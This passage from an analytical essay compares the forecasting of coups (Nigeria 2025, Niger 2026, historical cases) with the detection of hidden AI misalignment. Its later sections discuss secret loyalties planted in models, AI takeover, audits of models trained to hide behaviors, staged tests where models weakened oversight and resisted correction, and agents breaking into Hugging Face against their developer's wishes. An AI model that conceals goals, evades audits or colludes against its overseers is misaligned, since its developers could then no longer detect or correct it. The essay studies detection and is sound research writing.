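At least two of them allegedly knew about the plot and told nobody in authority. Erasmus Victor, a retired naval captain, told investigators that he had repeatedly advised Ma'aji against it, according to Premium Times' *Coup Suspect Reveals His Alleged Drafting to Recruit Financiers and What Followed* (2026). Ahmed Ibrahim, a police inspector who guarded the villa's gates, allegedly heard of the plan in early August. He is said to have taken the plotters' money and given them false hope of getting inside.

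If one person in about forty informed, we could guess that each had a 1 in 40 chance of doing so. The chance that none of the forty would have informed is then

(1 − 1/40)⁴⁰ = 0.36

So even at this rate, more than a third of similar plots would have had no informer. The true share is probably higher, since we know of this plot only because someone informed.

### Why many Nigerians suspected a ruse

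The military's account kept changing. On 4 October 2025 it said it had arrested officers for "indiscipline and breach of service regulations", according to the ICIR, a Nigerian investigative news organization. Two weeks later the website Sahara Reporters wrote that the officers had been planning a coup and that the government had canceled the Independence Day parade because of it. The military called the claims "entirely false and mischievous", according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Military Speaks On Report of Alleged Coup Plot*, and said it had canceled the parade for administrative reasons.

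The denial was narrower than it sounded, because the statement dealt mainly with the parade. But AFP's *Nigeria denies officers arrested over coup plot* (2025) reported it as a denial of the whole story, and readers probably took it that way too. Tinubu then replaced several military chiefs, including the chief of defence staff, Christopher Musa. On 26 January 2026 the military finally said that officers would stand trial for plotting against the government, as Mazumdaru (2026) reports in *Nigeria*, a Deutsche Welle article.

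Musa, by then defence minister, said a week later that the government had kept quiet so that other suspects wouldn't flee, according to African Business' *Nigeria roiled by alleged coup plot to topple Tinubu* (2026). His explanation is plausible for October but less so for January, because Sahara Reporters' coverage had already alerted any remaining suspects that the authorities knew.

Nigerians also had historical reasons for doubt. The country had gone three decades without a coup, and earlier rulers had announced plots that may not have existed. In 1995, Sani Abacha's military government jailed Olusegun Obasanjo, a former head of state, over what many Nigerians still call a "phantom coup".

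### Telling a real plot from an invented one

To tell a real plot from an invented one, we need evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the government had made the plot up. Confessions in custody are poor evidence because interrogators can extract them whether or not the plot was real.

The government's silence is better evidence that the plot was real. A ruler who invents a plot to justify a crackdown has to tell people about it, as Marcos did in the Philippines, but Nigeria's military spent months playing this plot down. The files also contain details that embarrass the state, such as the agency's apology to Ma'aji and the inspector at the president's gates. Someone fabricating a case would have little reason to include them.

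The strongest evidence would be records that the investigators did not create, and the files reportedly include bank statements, encrypted messages and hotel receipts. If banks and hotels confirm in court that their records date from before the arrests, that evidence will be hard to dismiss. But the investigators chose what went into the files, and even genuine payments and meetings may have had other purposes. For now, the evidence suggests that some officers were conspiring, but it is much less clear how close they came to acting.

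The six men on trial in the civilian court, including Victor and Ibrahim, have pleaded not guilty to 13 charges. They argued that investigators had coerced their statements and denied them lawyers, and that the written versions differed from the video recordings. On 5 November 2026 Justice Joyce Abdulmalik rejected the claims of coercion and torture and admitted both the statements and the recordings, according to Vanguard's *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters* (2026). Her ruling allows her to consider the statements but does not establish that they are true.

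A court martial is trying 36 serving officers, including Ma'aji. It postponed its own ruling on the defendants' statements until 5 October, according to allAfrica's *Military Postpones Ruling in Alleged Coup Plot Trial Against Tinubu* (2026). In his statements, Ma'aji admits the plot but describes its motive as patriotism. Musa calls the plot "genuine" in Premium Times' *Coup Plot Real, Suspects Now On Trial, Says Defence Minister* (2026), but says the plotters wanted only money. He isn't a neutral witness, since he says they planned to arrest him and to shoot him if he resisted.

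### Niamey, 29 August 2026

The attack in Niger began around midnight, when gunfire woke people near the international airport in the capital, Niamey. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), an Associated Press report, says soldiers took comrades hostage at Air Base 101, the airport's military section, while others fought near the presidential palace. State media reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guards sent against them and held out in the base for hours, until Russian troops stationed at the airport intervened on the ground and from the air. The army regained control of the base on Sunday the 30th, according to Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026).

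In its first statement, the junta blamed soldiers "who had breached military discipline and regulations", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mutiny attempt in Niger's capital brought under control* (2026). Nigeria's military had used almost the same phrase for its suspects. The description may have been partly right in Niger. A few days later, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded that the soldiers had clearly attacked strategic sites, but that the public evidence did not yet show an organized plan to take power. Powell and Thyne tentatively count the mutiny as a coup attempt.

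Most accounts describe the mutineers as young soldiers who had been fighting jihadist groups. A European diplomat told the Associated Press that some had come from the south and west, where the fighting was among the worst, and that they were trying to rally units outside the city. About a week earlier, an attack in the southern Dosso region had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers.

No tactical warning is publicly known, though a junta that had failed to act on one would have little reason to admit it. But there were plenty of signs of discontent. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou describes a 2025 mutiny at a garrison in Termit, where soldiers complained of poor living conditions and a lack of supplies. When senior officers flew in to negotiate, the soldiers detained them. Later that year a junior officer confronted General Moussa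 Salaou Barmou, a leading member of the junta, about how it was running the war.

### Guarding against generals

The head of the junta, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, knew from experience how a palace guard could overthrow a president. He had commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years when he used it to depose President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. The guard had helped defeat a coup attempt in March 2021, days before Bazoum took office, which would have given Bazoum some reason to trust it. Reports that Tchiani acted because he was about to lose his post suggest that Bazoum had begun to doubt him. But Bazoum may have wanted to replace Tchiani without knowing that he was planning a coup, and anyone in the guard who heard of the plan would normally have reported it to Tchiani.

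Once in power, Tchiani protected himself against a coup like his own. According to Moussa Traoure's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), he promoted senior officers with personal ties to him, and the guard received the best equipment and the safest postings. Regular units meanwhile suffered heavy losses at the front. Traoure considers anger among these soldiers more worrying for the region's juntas than a plot by generals, because replacing a general would not fix the soldiers' lack of ammunition.

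This suggests that the junta was guarding against the wrong people, but nobody outside the government seems to know whether its intelligence officers were also watching the wrong people. After Termit, the junta must have known that frontline troops were angry, but it apparently didn't know who would act or when. Those details are much harder to learn about thousands of soldiers in remote garrisons than about a few dozen generals in the capital.

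Its response still focused on senior figures. On 11 September Tchiani replaced Barmou, who had become chief of staff, and the authorities arrested a former defence minister. They may have had evidence of a conspiracy among people senior to the young soldiers, but they have not publicly made a convincing case for one. Favoring the guard also partly worked, since Tchiani stayed in power, though he needed Russian help.

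### Why the larger group may have leaked less

The chance that a plot leaks depends on how many people know about it and for how long. Even if hundreds of soldiers took part in Niger and about forty people in Nigeria, the plan in Niger may not have been more likely to leak, because many of the soldiers may have learned of it only that night or joined after the shooting had started.

Suppose each person who knows has a 0.2% chance of informing in any month. The figures below are illustrative:

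| | Long conspiracy | Sudden mutiny |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | 40 | 300 |
| Time they know | 12 months | 1 day |
| People × months | 480 | 10 |
| Chance that someone informs | 62% | 2% |

The alleged Nigerian plotters had to raise money, recruit officers and find a way into the villa. Each task took time and involved more people who might talk. Angry soldiers who already had weapons needed much less preparation. A mutiny may therefore be harder to detect than a carefully planned coup, even though its causes are more obvious.

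The two cases are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. They also differ in the plotters' ranks, their distance from the capital and the kind of government they opposed, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. The mutineers in Niger may have planned for months without anyone informing on them.

We also know far more about Nigeria than about Niger because journalists there obtained the story. If Sahara Reporters had not published it, the military might have kept describing the arrests as routine discipline. Tchiani's government may have stopped other plots in the same way without announcing them.

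## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares what observers knew in advance in the seven cases. These observers ranged from academics using public data to governments trying to save themselves. Portugal, Cyprus, Nigeria and Niger have separate rows because the paired cases turned out so differently. For a government watching for threats to itself, "where" means that it knew it was in serious danger.

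| Case | Who was watching | Where | When | Who | Longest notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force models, 1995–2015 | Researchers funded by the CIA | Mostly | No | No | Two years | None known |
| Forecasts since 2020 | Researchers and online crowds | Models mostly, crowds no | No | No | About a year | None known |
| Portugal, 1974 | American diplomats, attachés and CIA officers | Signs of trouble, but no clear warning | No | No | None | None |
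| Cyprus, 1974 | The CIA | Yes | Trigger only | Yes | Five weeks, then dropped | A vague message to the Greek government |
| Moscow, 1991 | The CIA and Moscow's mayor | Yes | Trigger, then a growing danger in the last days | Most of them | Nearly four months | A warning to Gorbachev without names |
| Turkey, 2016 | Turkish intelligence | Not until that day | Same day | One commander | Under seven hours | A flight ban and a base inspection |
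| Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, 1949–1968 | Their own security services | Often | Unclear | In many plots | Varied | Arrests, dismissals and executions |
| Nigeria, 2025 | The army's leaders | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unknown, but enough | Arrests |
| Niger, 2026 | The junta | Probably | No | No | None known | Fighting, with Russian help |

### How well the pattern holds

Forecasters can usually rank countries by risk fairly well, but they are poor at predicting when an attempt will come. People who learn the plotters' names usually get them from an insider, often with little time left to act.

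The evidence on ranking is strongest because researchers have scored their models on thousands of country-years. The evidence on timing is also consistent, since no model or crowd predicted the month of a coup.

The claim that informers come late has much less support. Major O.K. reported the Turkish plot only hours before it began, but Popov wrote his note two months before the Moscow coup, and Nigeria's informer came forward apparently before the plotters were ready. Late tips are also overrepresented among famous coups, because an early tip usually leads to arrests that few people hear about.

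Portugal fits the pattern badly because American analysts failed at the easiest part, the structural warning. It is also an exception to a rule for training analysts. The CIA's *Warning Course* (1983), a training outline, taught that warnings had almost never failed for lack of information and that the cause was invariably poor judgment. That describes Cyprus well, but in Lisbon the analysts lacked information because hardly anyone had talked to the captains. The rule probably works better for wars than for coups, since an army's preparations are much harder to hide than a few officers' conversations.

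In Cyprus, the CIA knew who might act long before it knew when, because the plotter, Ioannides, told it himself. The CIA course describes human sources as the most valuable guide to intentions and also the most vulnerable to deception. Ioannides may have both revealed his intentions and misled the CIA. The Moscow analysts also did better than the pattern suggests, because they inferred most of the plotters' names and identified a trigger whose date was set later. Niger is an exception in the other direction, since hundreds of soldiers took part and no informer is known.

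Some of these warnings were only partly right. The course taught analysts to check which part of a warning had failed, such as the nature of the threat, its probability or its timing, before calling it a false alarm. By that standard, Popov's note was a near miss, because he was mostly right about the plotters but wrong to suggest they might act the next day.

### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

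The proportion of successes in the table means very little, because whether a case becomes known depends partly on whether someone foresaw it.

Suppose officers plan 100 coups. The security service learns of 60 and stops 50 of those. The other 50 go ahead, including 10 that the service knew about. A researcher with only a list of launched coups would conclude that the service had detected 20% of the plots, when it had detected 60%.

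The same problem affects forecasts. If a government heeds a correct warning and stops the plot, the warning looks like a false alarm. But this can't excuse most false alarms. In the earlier scoring example, a model raised 200 alarms and caught 10 coup attempts. Suppose that for each of those 10, governments had also stopped two real plots in other flagged country-years. Precision would rise from 5% to

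(10 + 20) / 200 = 15%

so 85% of the alarms would still be false.

The cases also became public in ways that bias the sample in different directions. Congress chose Portugal and Cyprus because they had been surprises. The CIA itself published the documents that make its work on Moscow look good. The Nigerian plot is well known because Premium Times obtained the investigators' files and ran 16 reports on it in 17 days. Adding more cases like these would not cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how large each one is.

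A deeper problem is that a forecast can change what people do. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can still always find calibrated predictions, meaning that events happen as often as predicted. But it also shows that such predictions can be useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

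For example, imagine a fragile country with a 40% risk of a coup if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that cut the risk by three points. A forecast of 40% would remove the risk entirely and so be badly wrong, while a forecast of 10% would be correct, since

40 − (3 × 10) = 10

A second, calmer country might have a 10% risk regardless of what anyone publishes. The calibrated forecast would be 10% for both countries, so a reader could not tell from the forecast that one is far more fragile.

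Published coup forecasts probably have much less influence than this. CoupCast's sponsor gave the project away partly because its director doubted that the predictions affected policy. Warnings prevent the coups they predict mainly when they reach a ruler privately and name people he can arrest.

### Gartzke's argument that war is unpredictable

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke makes a more general argument about the limits of prediction. He writes about wars between states, but much of his reasoning also applies to coups. The "error term" is the part of a statistical equation that covers everything the variables don't explain.

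Gartzke starts from a puzzle that another political scientist, James Fearon, raised about why wars happen. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on terms that reflect the likely result instead of fighting. Those terms can take into account anything both sides know about their relative strength. They fight only if at least one of them misjudges what the other will accept, and each has a reason to bluff about this. If these mistakes followed a pattern, both sides would learn it and correct for it. The remaining mistakes are therefore unpredictable to them and to anyone who knows no more than they do.

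He compares this to poker. If every player always held the same known cards, the losers would fold at once and nobody would bet.

We can adapt his numerical example to a ruler facing his officers. Say that power is worth 100 and a coup has a 50% chance of success, so a fight is worth 50 to each side before costs. A coup would cost the ruler 20. It would cost the officers some amount *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 and which only they know. The ruler keeps *d* for himself and gives them the rest in pay, promotions and influence. They attack if a coup is worth more to them than the offer:

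50 − c > 100 − d, or c < d − 50

For any *d* between 50 and 100, the chance of a coup is therefore (d − 50) / 50. The ruler gets 30 on average if there is a coup (50 minus his cost of 20) and *d* if there isn't, so his expected payoff is

30 × (d − 50)/50 + d × [1 − (d − 50)/50]

The ruler's average payoff is highest, at 54.5, when he keeps *d* = 65, which makes the chance of a coup 15/50, or 30%. He could eliminate the risk by keeping only 50, but his payoff would then be 50.

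Gartzke's original article put the chance of war at 50% however high the costs. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected this, because Gartzke had overlooked that the side making the demand would consider its own costs. If a coup would cost the ruler 40 rather than 20, he would offer the officers more, and the risk of a coup would fall to 10%. Coletta and Gartzke conclude that the theory is hard to test, since researchers can't measure these costs well enough to know what percentage it predicts.

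In the example, the ruler knows the risk is 30% but not whether his own officers are among the 30% who will attack. A forecaster with the same information can do no better. Gartzke infers that theories like this are better at predicting peace than war, because they can rule out the many cases in which nobody has the motive or means to fight. The task force's results look similar. None of the 21 upheavals in its ten-year test began in the least risky two fifths of countries, but most of the riskiest countries had no upheaval either.

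This similarity only weakly supports Gartzke's argument. The task force's model might also be imprecise because infant mortality and regime type are crude measures, and better data might improve it. The argument implies that the improvement would eventually stop, but we can't tell from the coup forecasts how close they are to that point.

Gartzke also allows that an observer could predict a war by learning something one side has hidden from the other. An informer can reveal such a secret, so the theory doesn't rule out tactical warnings. An outsider might also judge the same evidence better than the ruler. The theory assumes that rulers judge their evidence correctly on average, but Gorbachev dismissed the warnings because he thought only a madman would attempt a coup.

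### Dangers that rulers see but can't remove

Brewer notes that most scholars think a history of coups helps to predict the next one. Every ruler knows whether his predecessors were overthrown, so this history would not help if rulers removed every danger they could see. Rulers must therefore be leaving some visible dangers in place, which remain predictable.

Money is one reason. The LSE students point out that governments often keep officers loyal with higher wages and bigger defense budgets. In an economic crisis, a government can no longer afford this, just when its officers have the most to complain about. Both the ruler and an outside forecaster can see the problem, but the ruler may not have the money to fix it.

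Precautions against a coup can also provoke one. Many rulers divide their security forces into rival units so that no single commander can seize power. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) begins with the puzzle of how dictators get away with this despite a significant risk that the military will retaliate. According to Brewer, sidelining powerful officers and relying on a small circle of loyalists can also increase the risk of a coup.

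Even a ruler with plenty of money may be unable to make a promise his officers will believe. He can offer them a pardon today and arrest them next year, once he has moved their troops away. Gartzke counts this kind of commitment problem as an exception to his theory, because it can lead two sides to fight even when neither is misinformed. He argues that it is rare between states but says it seems to matter more in civil wars. It is probably common in coups too, since no outside authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his officers.

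Analysts may have been able to identify the trigger in Moscow because the union treaty was going to transfer power to the republics, and the hardliners could not expect to get it back by waiting. In Cyprus, Makarios was about to remove the Greek officers through whom Ioannides could act. In both cases, the plotters faced a loss of power that outsiders could see coming. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that analysts trying to predict timing should look for deadlines after which a potential plotter would be too weak to act.

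Rulers may also be less careful than this account assumes. Beger and colleagues cite Hein Goemans's finding that leaders who lose a foreign war are more likely to face irregular removal, even though they know this and act strategically to survive. This could be because some dangers are unavoidable or, more simply, because leaders who misjudge wars also misjudge their officers.

### Kuran's theory of hidden preferences

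In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that some upheavals surprise even the people who take part in them. He observes that people who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of being insincere. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, and the people who dislike the government most are the first to switch.

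A tiny change can therefore have a huge effect. Imagine ten commanders, each of whom will join a revolt once a certain number of others have joined:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first commander rebels alone. Everyone else needs at least two others to go first, so the revolt stops there. If a quarrel over pay means the second commander needs only one other to go first, he joins the first, which is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have rebelled. An observer who interviewed all ten in private before and after the quarrel would have noticed almost no change.

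Kuran illustrates the theory with the revolutions in France, Russia and Iran. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled Iran, CIA analysts judged his position to be very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin said he expected to die before the revolution came.

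Kuran later used the theory to explain why the 1989 collapse of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he argued that such surprises would continue.

His definition of a revolution excludes a coup that only replaces one set of leaders with another, so his theory needs some adapting to cover such coups. It seems most useful for mutinies. In Niger, many soldiers may have been angry without knowing how many others would fight. If so, an informer could have reported the anger but not the size of the revolt. The theory is less useful for explaining how a small group like Ma'aji's starts plotting, since its members already know what the others think.

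The theory also helps to explain why coups fail. A conspirator may know every detail of the plan but not whether other units will obey. In Moscow, the plotters formally controlled the army, the KGB and the police, but the general whose troops were supposed to attack Yeltsin refused. A spy among the plotters may therefore help to predict an attempt but not whether it will succeed.

Kuran also warns against hindsight. After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had been hiding, and historians use them to explain why it was inevitable. Hindsight could make us too harsh on the Americans in Lisbon. Petitions like the captains' must often have led to nothing, so theirs was probably a less obvious sign of revolution at the time than it seems now.

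### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can harm a ruler. If he arrests the wrong generals, he loses experienced officers and gives the others a reason to plot against him. After a real coup attempt, a purge can spread far beyond the plotters, as happened in Turkey.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. The CIA course noted that too many repeated warnings weaken the message to be vigilant, and that discussing false alarms erodes the confidence of the officials who receive them. Even a useful forecaster can't avoid this. If 5% of his alarms are right and they are independent, the chance that ten in a row are wrong is

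0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

His readers would therefore often see ten false alarms in a row, even if his warnings were right several times as often as guesses. The State Department officials who joked about their Cyprus specialists may have been reacting to a record like this.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on what someone will do about it. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when a coup is coming, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a coup, *p*, satisfies

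p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

A foreign ministry that reviews an embassy's evacuation plan might gain 50 units if a coup happens and lose 1 if it doesn't. It should review the plan whenever the risk of a coup is above 1/51, or about 2%. A ruler who arrests a group of generals might gain 100 units if they are plotting and lose 100 if they are innocent. He should wait until the probability that they are plotting is above 50%. Warnings that are right 5% of the time are therefore good enough for the ministry but not for the ruler.

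These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds is realistic. That difference depends more on the action than on who takes it. A ruler can also take milder steps, such as asking more questions or confining troops to barracks for a night, which need much less evidence than an arrest. Turkey's generals took such steps when they grounded aircraft and inspected a base.

Waiting for better evidence leaves fewer and harder ways to respond. The CIA course taught that early warnings are usually ambiguous, but that the people receiving them still have many easy options. O.K.'s tip was specific enough to justify strong action, but it left the generals only hours to check it and decide what to do.

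### Planning for surprise

Outsiders can also prepare for coups without trying to predict each one. In her July 2026 guide for the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, Brewer advises planning for coups in the countries that matter most to the United States. Her criteria, none of which requires estimating how likely a coup is, include whether the country is a major ally or rival, has nuclear weapons, or hosts a military base that would be hard to replace.

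She also recommends building relationships with political and civic leaders outside the ruling elite before any coup happens. The American attachés in Lisbon had done nearly the opposite. Contacts outside the elite are useful even if they give no warning, because diplomats need to know whom to call the morning after a coup.

The guide then sets out what to do once a crisis begins. In the first twelve hours, officials should find out where the original leader is, how much support he has, and whether Americans are in danger. Over the next few days, they should carry out any evacuation and list the aid the country receives, since American law restricts aid after a military coup against an elected leader. A companion document, *Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026), covers crises that arrive with little or no warning and begins with the first six hours.

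Brewer lists risk factors that should prompt a closer look at a country, and she argues that the United States has more influence when democracy starts to erode than after a coup. Policymakers can act on that advice without knowing when a coup will happen, as long as they have a structural warning that the country is at risk, which forecasters can often provide.

This approach suits a foreign government, which usually survives being surprised by a coup, but a threatened ruler may lose power or his life on the first night. He can still prepare by making a coup less likely to succeed, as Tchiani did by favoring his presidential guard, but that brings back the risk of angering everyone he leaves out.

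## Using the coup record as a baseline for hidden AI misalignment

People who worry about advanced AI fear both AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group seizes power with the help of AI systems that obey them, and AI takeovers, in which misaligned systems seize power for themselves. Governments, companies and charities have limited effort to divide between these dangers. One argument for giving misalignment a larger share is that people are better at noticing human plots than AI plots.

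### The case for more work on misalignment

A person who wants to seize power normally has to recruit, pay and instruct other people, which leaves signs that the police, a court or a frightened colleague can act on. A misaligned AI system might not need to do any of this, and its developers may not know what signs to look for. On this view, existing institutions will stop many human plots anyway, but nobody will notice misaligned AI unless people work specifically on detecting it.

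Dave Banerjee makes a version of this argument in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). He considers secret loyalties, in which an AI system serves a particular person or group and conceals this from its developer, "structurally easier" to defend against than misalignment. For example, defenders can monitor the chat logs between people and AI systems, where a plotter's instructions would presumably appear, instead of everything the systems produce. Secret loyalties at different companies are also uncorrelated, whereas similar training methods might produce the same misalignment at several companies at once.

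*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* gives more reasons. (A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.) Someone who plants a secret loyalty has to tamper with the training data, the model or the people checking it, which can leave traces in logs and files. The risk of losing their career or freedom may also deter them. And only a limited number of people could plausibly benefit, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them. When a goal arises by accident in training, there is no tampering to detect and nobody to deter, and the goal could be almost anything.

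But the same essay points out that a human attacker can find out which tests a company uses and keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Ordinary training isn't designed to defeat the tests. So a planted loyalty could be harder to find than an accidental goal, even though the person who planted it is easier to catch.

A difference in detectability alone doesn't show that misaligned AI deserves more work. Misalignment would also have to be likely and harmful enough to matter, and the extra work would have to make people better at detecting or preventing it.

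### The case that human plots are hidden too

People also miss human plots, as they did in Portugal in 1974 and for months in Turkey before July 2016. Plotters who use AI might be even harder to catch.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a secret loyalty could be very hard to detect, especially if the company that built the AI is far ahead of the people overseeing it. The head of a company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors without any other human knowing.

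Early versions of secret loyalties already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that people can train them into freely downloadable models and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor can only message the model and read its answers.

Some loyalties may also arise by accident. *How do secret loyalties differ* gives the possible example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which looked up Musk's views before answering. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, discovering a deliberate one will be weaker evidence against whoever planted it.

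Davidson and colleagues call AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover "but much more neglected". In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar reports knowing of only a few dozen people working on the problem. The charity still ranks AI takeover as its top problem. These positions are compatible, because an extra researcher may achieve more on the smaller problem if hardly anyone is working on it.

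A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a human takeover might prevent something worse. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value but remove the risk of an AI takeover, which would destroy nearly all of it. The human takeover would then be an improvement whenever that risk was above 10%. Another commenter replied that an AI-enabled coup leaves a human in charge only if the AI hands over the power it has seized. Such coups would therefore happen mostly where alignment was going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

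The disagreement matters less for detection than for other work, because many measures help against both dangers. Davidson and colleagues list alignment audits, monitoring of AI systems for suspicious behavior, and security against insiders who might tamper with training.

### How often audits find a planted goal

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has unintended or hidden goals. The best-known blind test of such audits is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

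Three out of four is a recall of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The difference in the teams' access is more informative. The fourth team was in much the same position as the American attachés in Lisbon, who had hardly any sources among the plotters.

The audit may also have been easier because the goal was planted. *How do secret loyalties differ* notes that the auditors identified the goal after finding the training data used to implant it. An accidental goal might have no such data behind it. Asking the model directly was less reliable. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that it had mixed success in blind audits with realistic levels of access.

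A much larger test followed in 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, took 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a particular country. They trained each behavior into a model in two ways and then trained the models in two ways not to admit to it, which made

14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the planted behavior.

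With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The continuations sometimes included things the audited model did not reveal in conversation. Tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than this one, though some helped with particular kinds of model.

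The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded over 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The same tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. Results also varied with the type of behavior. The basic agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

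Real audits could do better or worse than these figures. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But the main audited models were versions of Llama 3.3, which is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a more capable model might be better at concealment.

Ten guesses also make the success rate look better than a single guess would. An agent could succeed with nine wrong answers and one right one, much as a coup forecaster can catch most coups by flagging a fifth of the world's countries.

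### What these audits can't measure

In both studies, the researchers had planted something and the auditors knew they were looking for it. That is like telling a security service that some of its officers are plotting and asking which ones. In practice, auditors also have to decide whether there is anything to find, and they may wrongly conclude that a model has a hidden goal.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns auditors that, under one prompt, a model with nothing planted in it still invents a goal. A single confession from a model is therefore weak evidence, as it was from the Nigerian officers in custody. The invented goals are usually vague and change from one answer to the next, so an auditor can ask many times and check for consistency.

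The table puts the coup record and the larger audit on the same measures:

| | Statistical coup forecasts | Governments watching their own officers | *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population watched | 150 to 190 countries | Mainly the armed forces of one country | 56 models |
| Base rate | About 1.2% a year | Unknown | 100%, by design |
| Recall | About 80% if they flag the riskiest fifth | Unknown | 35.5% to 58.0% |
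| False alarms | About 95% of alarms | Unknown | Not measurable, since every model had a planted behavior |
| Lead time | Up to two years, without a date | Hours to months | Not tested |

The recall figures do not show that coups are easier to detect than misaligned AI. A coup forecast succeeds if the right country is among the thirty or so on its list, whereas an audit has to describe the hidden behavior, which is closer to naming the plotters. Governments face a task more like an audit, but selection effects prevent anyone from calculating their recall.

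AI takeover attempts also have no real-world base rate, because none has been confirmed, while coup researchers have hundreds of attempts to study. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno says studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has a lasting goal incompatible with human control. In staged tests, though, models have concealed their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction.

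The absence of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. Suppose auditors examined 100 deployed models with a test that finds 58% of hidden goals, and found none. If *r* is the true share of models with such goals, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.58r)¹⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.05, so the result would still be compatible with one model in twenty having a hidden goal. Even that calculation assumes that the test works as well on accidental goals as on planted ones, and that the models are independent, although many come from the same few companies.

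It isn't clear what to count when estimating a comparable rate for AI. Coup researchers use the country-year as their unit, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If those copies misbehave together, that could count as one event or thousands.

### One test at two base rates

The missing base rate matters because it determines what an alarm means. Imagine a test that flags 75% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The probability that a flagged model is really misaligned is

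(base rate × 0.75) / (base rate × 0.75 + (1 − base rate) × 0.05)

The table applies the test to 1,000 models, first with the base rate of coup attempts and then with a much higher one:

| | Base rate of 1.2% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | 12 | 200 |
| Misaligned models flagged | 9 | 150 |
| Sound models flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Chance that a flagged model is misaligned | 15% | 79% |
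| Chance that an unflagged model is misaligned | 0.3% | 6% |

A company that assumed the lower rate would expect most alarms to be false and might reasonably start with further tests. At the higher rate, it would have a strong case for withdrawing a flagged model at once, and it would still have reason to worry about the unflagged ones. The numbers are invented, but a better test alone can't settle the matter while estimates of the base rate differ this much. Using the 1.2% from coups would be arbitrary, since the frequency of coups isn't evidence of how often AI training goes wrong.

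Auditors can repeat a test, which gives them a big advantage over anyone watching for coups. If a second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, a model that failed both would have a 73% chance of being misaligned even at the lower base rate. *AuditBench*'s agent questioned every model in sixteen separate conversations, with the model's memory wiped after each one, which the CIA could not have done with General Ioannides. Repetition helps less if the tests share a weakness, because the same deception may then work on all of them.

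### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows how long a developer can take to notice that its own agents are working together against its wishes, though it was not an attempted takeover.

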